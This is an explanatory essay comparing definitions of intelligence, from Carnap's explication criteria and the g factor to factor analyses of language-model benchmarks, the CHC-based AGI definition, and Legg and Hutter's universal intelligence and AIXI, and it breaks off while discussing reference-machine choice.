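# Competing definitions of intelligence and the phenomena each makes central

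## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is a property that people ascribe to one another, to some animals and to some machines. Psychologists measure it with tests, biologists compare it across species, and engineers try to build it, but they do not agree on what it is. Depending on the definition, intelligence is what mental tests have in common, the ability to reach goals, the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes, prediction, fast learning, abstraction, or a mind's capacity to examine its own thinking. These mostly go together in an ordinary adult but often don't in a machine, so the same program can count as highly intelligent under one definition and not intelligent at all under another.

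*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Among the psychologists, Lewis Terman defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Edwin Boring equated it with whatever intelligence tests measure. Among the AI researchers, Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems", and Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time".

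Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions on their list express one idea in different words. They identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent copes when goals and environments change. On this account, learning and understanding need no separate mention, because an agent without them would not succeed across a wide range of goals and environments.

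Some definitions of intelligence differ in substance, not just in wording. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter do not want resource limits in the definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Wang quotes them calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". Suppose a machine finds the best answer by trying every possibility for a thousand years. Taking that long makes it less intelligent under Kurzweil's definition but not under Legg and Hutter's. Wang compares the situation to a mountain in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from the front and a cliff from the side. He argues that each definition is a view of the whole human mind, and that people who generalize from different views end up building different machines.

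### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

Part of the confusion comes from using "definition" to mean two different things, which Wang separates. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a term, and anyone can check it by survey. A working definition is a researcher's or team's proposal for how they will use the term to guide their research, and others may or may not adopt it. The dictionary definition of "artificial intelligence" is easy, since it is whatever AI researchers do. A reviewer can use that definition to decide whether a paper belongs at a conference, but researchers can't use it to decide what to build.

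Many researchers think debating the definition of intelligence is a waste of time, because sciences tend to get good definitions only after the work has matured. Wang agrees that research should not wait for a generally accepted definition, but he argues that anyone who claims to be doing AI already has a working definition, which shows in their choice of goals and tests. Leaving it unstated, he argues, is a problem because if half of a project's design rests on one idea of intelligence and half on an incompatible one, engineering cannot repair it.

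He also explains why psychologists could get by with less care. Human beings have rather similar innate abilities, so a person who solves more test problems is probably a better learner too, and a test of problem solving is indirectly a test of learning. This doesn't hold for machines, because an engineer can build a system that does well on an IQ test but can neither do nor learn anything else.

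### Carnap's method

To judge working definitions, Wang borrowed a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set it out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called it explication: replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some theory better. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the procedure into two steps. The researcher first pins down informally which everyday concept is at issue, by giving clear cases where it applies and clear cases where it doesn't, and only then states rules for the replacement. Because the starting concept is vague, Carnap thought it made no sense to call a replacement right or wrong. It can only be more or less satisfactory, and he gave four criteria for that:

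1. Similarity. In most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness. The rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. The new concept helps researchers to state many general laws.
4. Simplicity. The new concept is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

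Carnap's example of a successful explication is "fish". The everyday word once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and which Brun, simplifying somewhat, describes as cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates. The new concept excluded whales, which made it less similar to the everyday one, and fishmongers had no reason to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that biologists adopted it because it was useful for their research. Whales have lungs, warm blood and milk, so a biologist who groups them with cod can say very little about the group as a whole.

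Scholars in Carnap's day attacked one another's definitions of "probability", but Carnap looked at what each of them was trying to define. He found that the word covered two concepts. One is degree of confirmation, or how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a detective says that the gardener is probably guilty. The other is relative frequency in the long run, which a gambler can mean when giving the probability of a six as one in six. According to Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap held that no broader concept covers both, so an argument about "probability" is confused until the speaker says which one they mean.

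Intelligence could turn out like either example. Perhaps it is one concept with a badly drawn boundary, as fish was when it included whales, and the task is to work out what to exclude. Or perhaps people have been using one word for several things. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, leans towards the second possibility. He doubts that there will be a universal definition and suggests that arguments would be more precise if English had a separate word for each facet of intelligence.

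### The criteria applied to intelligence

For Wang, similarity means that a definition of intelligence can be neither too narrow nor too broad. The average human being must meet it, but it can't be limited to humans, because people talk sensibly about intelligent animals and would talk sensibly about intelligent aliens. It must also exclude a program for sorting lists. Exactness, as he applies it, rules out defining intelligence through "mind" or "thinking", which are at least as hard to define. Mathematics can make a definition more exact, but somebody still has to interpret the symbols when applying them to a real system. A fruitful definition helps a designer decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. A simple definition uses a few features from which many others follow.

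Chen, who wants a definition that permits fair comparison between people and machines, adds two checks for fruitfulness. Researchers should be able to test for intelligence, as defined, with reasonable resources, and those who score higher on the test should also do better in similar situations outside it. The second check matters because a number is not necessarily useful. Carnap ranked quantitative concepts such as temperature above comparative ones such as "warmer", and comparative ones above yes-or-no classes. But he also recalled psychological quantities that researchers had defined exactly, by a precise description of tests, and then dropped because no laws connected them to anything else.

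A definition can easily do well on some criteria by doing badly on others. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the speed at which someone solves 1,000 mathematical equations, which is exact and simple but far from what anyone means by the word. The philosophers Dutilh Novaes and Reck say that for a follower of Carnap, the tension is between similarity and fruitfulness, because a replacement concept has to stay close to the old one while doing something the old one could not.

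Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but doubts its similarity to ordinary usage and its fruitfulness. The ideal agent in their theory has unlimited computing power, and people do not usually regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Someone who agrees with Wang on all four criteria could still be unsure whether the definition is a good one, because that depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

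Researchers don't agree on how to weight the four criteria. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum whose weights each researcher sets subjectively, and he concedes that it is hard even to measure how well a definition meets any one criterion. Chen rejects any definition with a serious deficiency on even one of the four. Carnap used simplicity mainly to choose between candidates that were about equally fruitful. Using the same four criteria, Wang defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen defined it as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. So the criteria can eliminate bad candidates, such as the 1,000 equations, but they do not by themselves determine which definition is best.

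### How a definition picks out what needs explaining

A definition's fruitfulness depends on which facts a researcher wants laws about, and the definition itself influences that choice. Nguyen writes that concepts in science "determine what phenomena are to be explained", as well as what counts as evidence and as progress.

A definition of intelligence determines which facts a theory of intelligence has to explain and which it can ignore. Suppose a chess program beats every human player, while a pupil who took up the game this afternoon loses but already plays respectably. If intelligence is skill, the program is the more intelligent of the two, and the theory has to explain how it finds its moves, including how far ahead it searches, how it evaluates a position, and why it sees a sacrifice that a grandmaster misses. The pupil's play is of little interest. If intelligence is learning, the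 theory has to explain how the pupil improved so much in a few hours and a handful of games. It can ignore the program's play if the program is no better on its thousandth day than on its first.

A badly chosen definition can exclude the very thing it was meant to define. Wang discusses the habit of defining AI as getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Under this definition, a problem stops qualifying once a program solves it, so the field becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet", an old joke that Wang repeats.

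The philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, worries about a different problem, that the word "intelligence" may be redundant. Scientists often use it interchangeably with "cognition" or "rationality", and if it means no more than those words do, they could drop it. He proposes that an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (it changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed and adaptive (it changes suitably in the light of past dealings with the world). He took these four features from what existing definitions tend to share, and did not mention brains, species or internal mechanism, to avoid favouring one kind of system in advance.

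Coelho Mollo treats cognition as a broader notion than intelligence. It includes perception, automatic habits and innate routines, and may include processes in plants and bacteria, depending on the evidence. He wants a threshold for intelligence, though a vague one, because saying that a bacterium has very low intelligence would add nothing to saying that it has cognition. Rationality is narrower than intelligence in most respects and concerns how close a choice comes to some standard of what is best, but it can exist in a single domain. He counts Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as rational within their games because they chose winning moves, but not as intelligent, because they lack generality.

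The standard objection to any account based on behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that answers every possible input by looking up a sensible response in a gigantic table. It would behave like a person, but Block thought it was plainly not intelligent. Coelho Mollo answers that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that his account is a practical guide for real systems and may fail in contrived cases. That is a fair answer for his purposes, though it gives up some exactness, as he accepts. The phrase "often enough" has no precise value, and he says he is not after a strict definition.

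### Prior, sample efficiency, generalization and description length

Four technical terms come up in most of the rival definitions.

A prior is what a learner knows or assumes about a task before seeing any examples of it. Someone who has played bridge for twenty years brings stronger priors to a new card game with tricks and trumps than someone who has never played cards.

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can point out giraffes after seeing one in a picture book is more sample-efficient, at that task, than an image classifier that needs a thousand labelled photographs. Prior knowledge complicates such comparisons. A bridge player will pick up a new card game in fewer hands than a novice, but she is not necessarily the better learner.

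Generalization is doing well on cases that were not among the examples used for learning. If two pupils practise the same twenty sums, and one learns to add while the other memorizes the answers, both will get the same marks on a test made of those sums. Only the first has generalized, because she can also add two numbers she has never seen together. Generalization comes in degrees, since a new sum of the same type requires less generalization than a word problem that the pupil has to recognize as addition.

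Description length, written K and also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. For a string of symbols x and a fixed programming language U,

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p such that running p in U prints x.

A thousand-digit string that alternates 0 and 1 has a small K because a short program can print "01" five hundred times. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a thousand, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Of all binary strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A string can look random and still have a small K. The first million binary digits of pi show no obvious pattern, but a short program computes them.

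K gives a formal meaning to the claim that one explanation or environment is simpler than another. Its value depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between them. This difference hardly matters for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. No program can calculate K for every string, so in practice researchers often use file compressors, which can show that a string has a short description but not that it lacks a shorter one.

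### Five test cases

Definitions are easiest to compare when they have to give a verdict on the same things. These five pull them apart:

1. A chess program stronger than any human. It plays no other game, and it does not improve from one match to the next.
2. Natural selection. Over many generations it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, without a brain, a plan or any foresight.
3. A person who receives a billion dollars. Overnight she can bring about a great many things that were out of her reach, and her brain is the same as it was the day before.
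4. A pupil who learns a new game from one demonstration. She plays it legally and not very well, and she has played other games before.
5. A frontier language model of 2026, that is, one of the most capable systems of the kind that learns from vast quantities of text. It has a very wide range of skills, and it acquired them from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

People already judge most of these cases in everyday speech. They would call the pupil bright and the heiress lucky, and few would call natural selection intelligent. Wang excludes natural selection on principle. He reserves "intelligence" for adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, whereas in evolution changes arise independently of experience and selection keeps some of them afterwards. A definition doesn't have to follow everyday usage, just as zoologists didn't have to accept the everyday view that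 whales are fish. But a definition that departs from usage is less similar to the ordinary concept, and it should be fruitful enough to justify the departure.

A definition has no settled usage to override in the case of language models. Nguyen collects some of the verdicts. One research team judged that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could reasonably pass for an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that such models are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said that AI systems were not even as smart as a household cat because they could not plan or reason well. Another critic saw only "hugely overparameterized capability", meaning skill gained through enormous models and endless training towards benchmarks. Nguyen thinks these people have different facets of intelligence in mind.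 A newer model that planned and reasoned well would therefore meet LeCun's objection but not the last critic's, which is about how the skill was acquired.

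## Intelligence as what mental tests have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average better than most at completing patterns of shapes and doing sums in their heads. If time spent reading had come at the expense of time spent on puzzles, vocabulary and puzzle scores might have been unrelated, or good readers might have been worse at puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904, and it is the main thing that any theory treating intelligence as what mental tests have in common must explain.

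Researchers call the pattern the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it has held up across test batteries, populations and cultures. A single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

### The g factor

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general quantity, g, plus something of its own. If all scores are on the same scale, with an average of zero and equal spread, a person's score on test i is

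score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly it correlates with g. The remainder, eᵢ, covers everything else, including skills that only this test needs and luck on the day. If the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for patterns and 0.6 for arithmetic. Then the tests must correlate as follows:

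- vocabulary and patterns: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- patterns and arithmetic: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice, researchers see only the correlations and work backwards to the loadings, a procedure called factor analysis. Here the square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading is also the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that g accounts for: 64% for vocabulary, 49% for patterns and 36% for arithmetic, or about half on average.

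Three tests are a weak check on the idea, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the check stronger. If the tests share only g, a fourth test with a loading of 0.5 has to correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If it correlates with vocabulary at 0.60 instead, those two tests share something besides g.

Real tests often share something besides g, so psychologists have added factors beneath it. In the standard scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, g is at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

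Two of the broad abilities matter most for the argument about machines. Fluid ability is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems where past learning is little help, such as working out which shape completes a new pattern. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired, such as knowing what "frugal" means. A retired lawyer and a quick fifteen-year-old could get the same total score with very different mixes of the two. The AI researcher François Chollet later based a definition of intelligence on something close to fluid ability.

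### Why the tests correlate

Krakauer separates g as a statistic from g as a cause. The statistic summarizes a table of correlations between test scores, and hardly anyone disputes it. Different psychologists have independently put together test batteries whose g factors correlate with one another above 0.95. Factor analysis cannot settle whether a single thing in the mind or brain produces the correlations between test scores.

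Those who believe in a common cause have proposed several candidates. Spearman thought of g as mental energy, Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and others have identified it with a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that the correlations could arise without any common cause. Under their theory, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows. A child with more words can follow harder arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus some help from the other:

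vocabulary = V + m × reasoning

reasoning = R + m × vocabulary

Suppose V and R vary by the same amount from child to child, and independently of each other. The correlation between the finished abilities is then 2m / (1 + m²). With m = 0.3, this is 0.55, nearly equal to the correlation between vocabulary and patterns in the earlier example, even though this model contains no g.

The two accounts can predict the same correlations, so only evidence about growth or interventions can distinguish them. If g is a common cause, teaching a child vocabulary should not change her reasoning, while anything that alters the cause should move all her scores, roughly in proportion to their loadings. Under mutualism, gains in vocabulary should lead to later gains in reasoning, and correlations should start weak and grow as the abilities help one another. Training studies that find no such spread don't refute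 mutualism outright, because many very weak links can add up to sizable correlations, and a small study could easily miss a weak link.

Boring avoided the question of what intelligence is by defining it as whatever the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, and it is exact. But it makes every intelligence test right by definition, so no one could discover that a test measured intelligence badly. Deciding that a vocabulary test counts and a juggling test doesn't requires some other idea of intelligence. The definition also doesn't explain why scores on different tests correlate, or why g predicts education, job performance and health.

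### Factor analyses of language models

Factor analysis can be applied to any group of test-takers, so researchers have tried it on language models, with benchmarks (standard sets of questions) in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two early attempts. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted poorly, which they attributed to a small sample. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort benchmarks into the broad abilities of CHC theory. That grouping did not fit the models' scores, but a strong general factor did. They judged that "achievement" described this factor better than "intelligence", because it resembled crystallized ability and they found little evidence of fluid ability.

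Newer work continued to find general factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reported one across the benchmarks of a public leaderboard, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported one across a different set of benchmarks. Kearns and Krakauer ran their own analyses.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors | Largest factor |
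|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general | 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of variance |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Shared variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to each test, so 72% of it is less than 72% of the total variance. Krakauer's method also gives high figures when there are few tests. With five, the largest component would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. His 90% therefore doesn't show that language models have twice as much g as people.

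Researchers disagree somewhat about whether one factor is enough. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor but reports that up to three were stronger than random data would produce. Krakauer saw hints of a second factor among models released after September 2024, which use more computation to reason before answering, but he had complete scores for only four such models, too few to confirm it.

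### From a common factor to a general ability

Suppose a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen without recording their ages. Vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic, and both would correlate with shoe size, because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that mostly reflected differences in age.

Language models differ in ways that could have the same effect. Some have hundreds of times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as others, or were trained with far more computing power. Newer models are better at nearly everything because their makers set out to improve on the old ones.

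Kearns checked for the effect of model size. The 4,395 openly available models he studied, the largest with more than 140 billion parameters, had each attempted 19 kinds of task, from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. Size accounted for just under half of the differences between models on the general factor. When he removed its effect from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

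He concludes that the general factor is an illusion produced by size, but his results don't support so strong a conclusion. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. The single dominant factor split into two large ones in his preferred analysis, which allowed for size and also replaced a straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. But using the curve without allowing for size produced nearly the same result, so the curve seems to have caused the split. Nor does a split rule out g, since human test scores also split into broad abilities, and psychologists find g in the correlations between those abilities.

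Krakauer similarly controlled for release date. After he removed the steady improvement over time, the largest component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance, but every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Neither he nor Kearns controlled for training compute, which is probably more important, since a small model trained for a long time can beat a larger one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found a high correlation between models' capabilities and training compute. Models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Size and release date do not fully explain the general factor, but compute and shared training might account for much of what is left.

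If compute fully explained the correlations between models' test scores, there would still be a general factor of a sort, with compute as its common cause, much as Jensen thought neural efficiency was in people. But this factor would not show that any particular model has a general ability that it applies to every task, because a factor describes differences between members of a group. If a hundred models all answered every question correctly, their scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no general factor, even though each model would be extremely versatile.

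Something like this may already be happening. Krakauer compared seven models from the year to March 2024 with seven from the following six months. Average scores rose from 59% to 80%, while the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He takes this as a sign that models are diversifying as laboratories specialize. The evidence is weak because each group had only seven models and scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum.

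Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. The subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. When five tests load about equally on a component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so the average correlation between them has to be near −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with writing code, are more informative.

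### The well-educated adult as a yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take the list of abilities to check from CHC theory, which is based on research on humans. An evaluator can score a single system against this list without testing a population of models. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score.

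| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
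| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a rotated shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 had mastered all of mathematics but could remember nothing from the day before, a profile that in a person would indicate a neurological disorder. Developers partly work around the lack of memory by giving a model a very long text to refer to while it answers, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on work that takes days or weeks. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its scores cannot be assumed to apply to the systems of 2026.

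The total adds up the broad abilities with equal weights and is not a measure of g. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. They warn that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares other ways of averaging that penalize such gaps more heavily. If an evaluator multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, one zero would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero.

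*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming exactly whom a machine has to match, though the definition leaves open whether performing well in response to a prompt is enough. A deeper doubt is whether a list drawn from human beings suits machines at all. CHC theory's broad abilities are groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and Ilić and Gignac could not reproduce those groups in language models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives 16 broad abilities from the human literature, including smell, touch and bodily coordination, but Hendrycks and colleagues left the physical ones off their list. They say they started from people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objects that IQ is tied to a single species.

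### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject ranking minds on one scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and point out that there are very many goals and environments, with no neutral way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

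Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange", meaning that machines combine strengths and weaknesses in ways people don't expect. An image classifier can recognize objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and then label a strawberry a toy poodle. If intelligence is measured on a single scale, a mistake that no human would make seems to show that the system is far below human level. They reply that people fall for optical illusions and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A system could therefore excel at a very broad range of tasks and still fail at some that seem trivially easy.

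Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but for the reason Wang gave, even a high score is poor evidence of what else a machine can do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker for human beings. Like the psychologist Howard Gardner, they say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, but a century of test results shows consistently positive correlations, at least among the skills that psychologists usually test. A single number loses information about a person, but it isn't arbitrary in the way it might be for a machine.

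GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, and higher on seven, so it ranks above GPT-4 however an evaluator weights them. Weights can change the ranking when each system is better at some abilities, as with GPT-5 and an ordinary adult.

To judge how much a failure matters, a researcher also has to find out how many other tasks depend on the missing ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that one absurd error proves little, since mistaking a strawberry for a poodle may be an isolated blind spot. An inability to form new memories, however, affects every job that lasts longer than a day, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst parts.

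### The five cases

The chess program has only one skill, so there is no other skill for that one to correlate with. It would score almost zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so it is not intelligent by this definition, however well it plays.

Natural selection cannot sit a test. The definition has no way to score it, and a psychologist would see no reason to try.

The woman with the billion dollars would get the same scores as the day before, apart from the effects of luck and perhaps a bad night's sleep. By this definition, her intelligence has not changed, which is also what most people would say.

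The pupil's quick grasp of a new game is some evidence of fluid ability, though her experience with other games helped. A psychologist would want to compare her with other children her age who had seen the same demonstration, and to see how she does on quite different tests. If she does better than her peers on those tests too, she is bright by this definition.

People who accept the definition disagree about the frontier language model. Anyone who goes by the score alone, as Boring did, has to call a model with a high IQ score highly intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would want to see its scores on all ten abilities, and would not call it AGI while any serious gap remained. For someone who thinks g is a cause of human differences, the model's IQ score has no clear meaning, because the correlations that make such a score informative come from testing people.

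## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The same person can cook a meal, find her way around a foreign city, settle into a new job and win at cards. These tasks have little in common, and humans did not evolve to do some of them. Defining intelligence as achieving goals makes this breadth of success the thing to explain. A single agent can have this breadth, so unlike g, it does not depend on how members of a group differ from one another.

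In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula. They had distilled the informal definition from ten earlier ones. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn, for instance, had called intelligence the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and profiting requires some kind of goal. The "wide range" comes from definitions that mention new problems or new situations.

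Other definitions list particular abilities. One that 52 experts signed includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter don't list abilities because they regard intelligence as the effect of these abilities. A machine might get the same effect from abilities that no human has.

### The formula, term by term

The formal definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

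Here Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, and the sum runs over environments μ. V is how well the agent does in each environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is that environment's weight.

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment is any rule for choosing the next observation and reward, provided a computer could calculate the probabilities. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

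Reward works as it does in animal training. A trainer can't tell a dog in words what to do, but can teach it almost any trick by giving it a treat when it does the right thing. In a narrow sense, the dog's only goal is to get treats. Similarly, the agent in the formula always tries to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it, so the formula needs no separate term for goals. Later theorists have loosened this part of the framework, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets an agent have preferences over whole histories, with no reward signal.

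V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment. If rewards are simply added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to about 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but somebody has to pick the rate, and for any rate there are tasks that need more foresight. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

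The remaining term is the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. K(μ) is the environment's description length, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth.

Simple environments are favoured because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that the simpler rule is right. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for making that assumption.

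*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The IQ example does little to answer this objection, because it shows that test designers value simplicity, not that the world is simple.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against several simple agents. An agent that acts at random does badly in nearly every environment. A basic learner that records which action earned the highest reward after each observation does better, because most environments have some pattern it can exploit. It still fails on a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Climbing and then sliding earns over five times as much as resting for two turns, so an agent that looks two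 steps ahead beats one that looks only one ahead. This ranking seems right, although Legg and Hutter admit that for more complex agents it is usually hard to work out which would score higher.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) to every computable environment μ it might be in. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments in which that observation was more likely. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI scores highest because universal intelligence is expected reward under these same weights, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes it. No one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even with K the planning would take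 far too long.

### What happens when the weights change

The value of K depends on the choice of programming language, called the reference machine. A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist earns 0.5 in each, and a specialist earns 1 in environment C and nothing elsewhere.

| | A | B | C | Score |
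|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The generalist wins easily. But another reference machine could have a short program for C and a longer one for A, which would swap the weights of A and C. The generalist would still score 0.4375, but the specialist would score 0.5 and win, even though neither agent has changed and the description lengths of A and C have each changed by only two bits.

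Jan Leike and Hutter later proved that the problem is as bad as it could be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward from then on.

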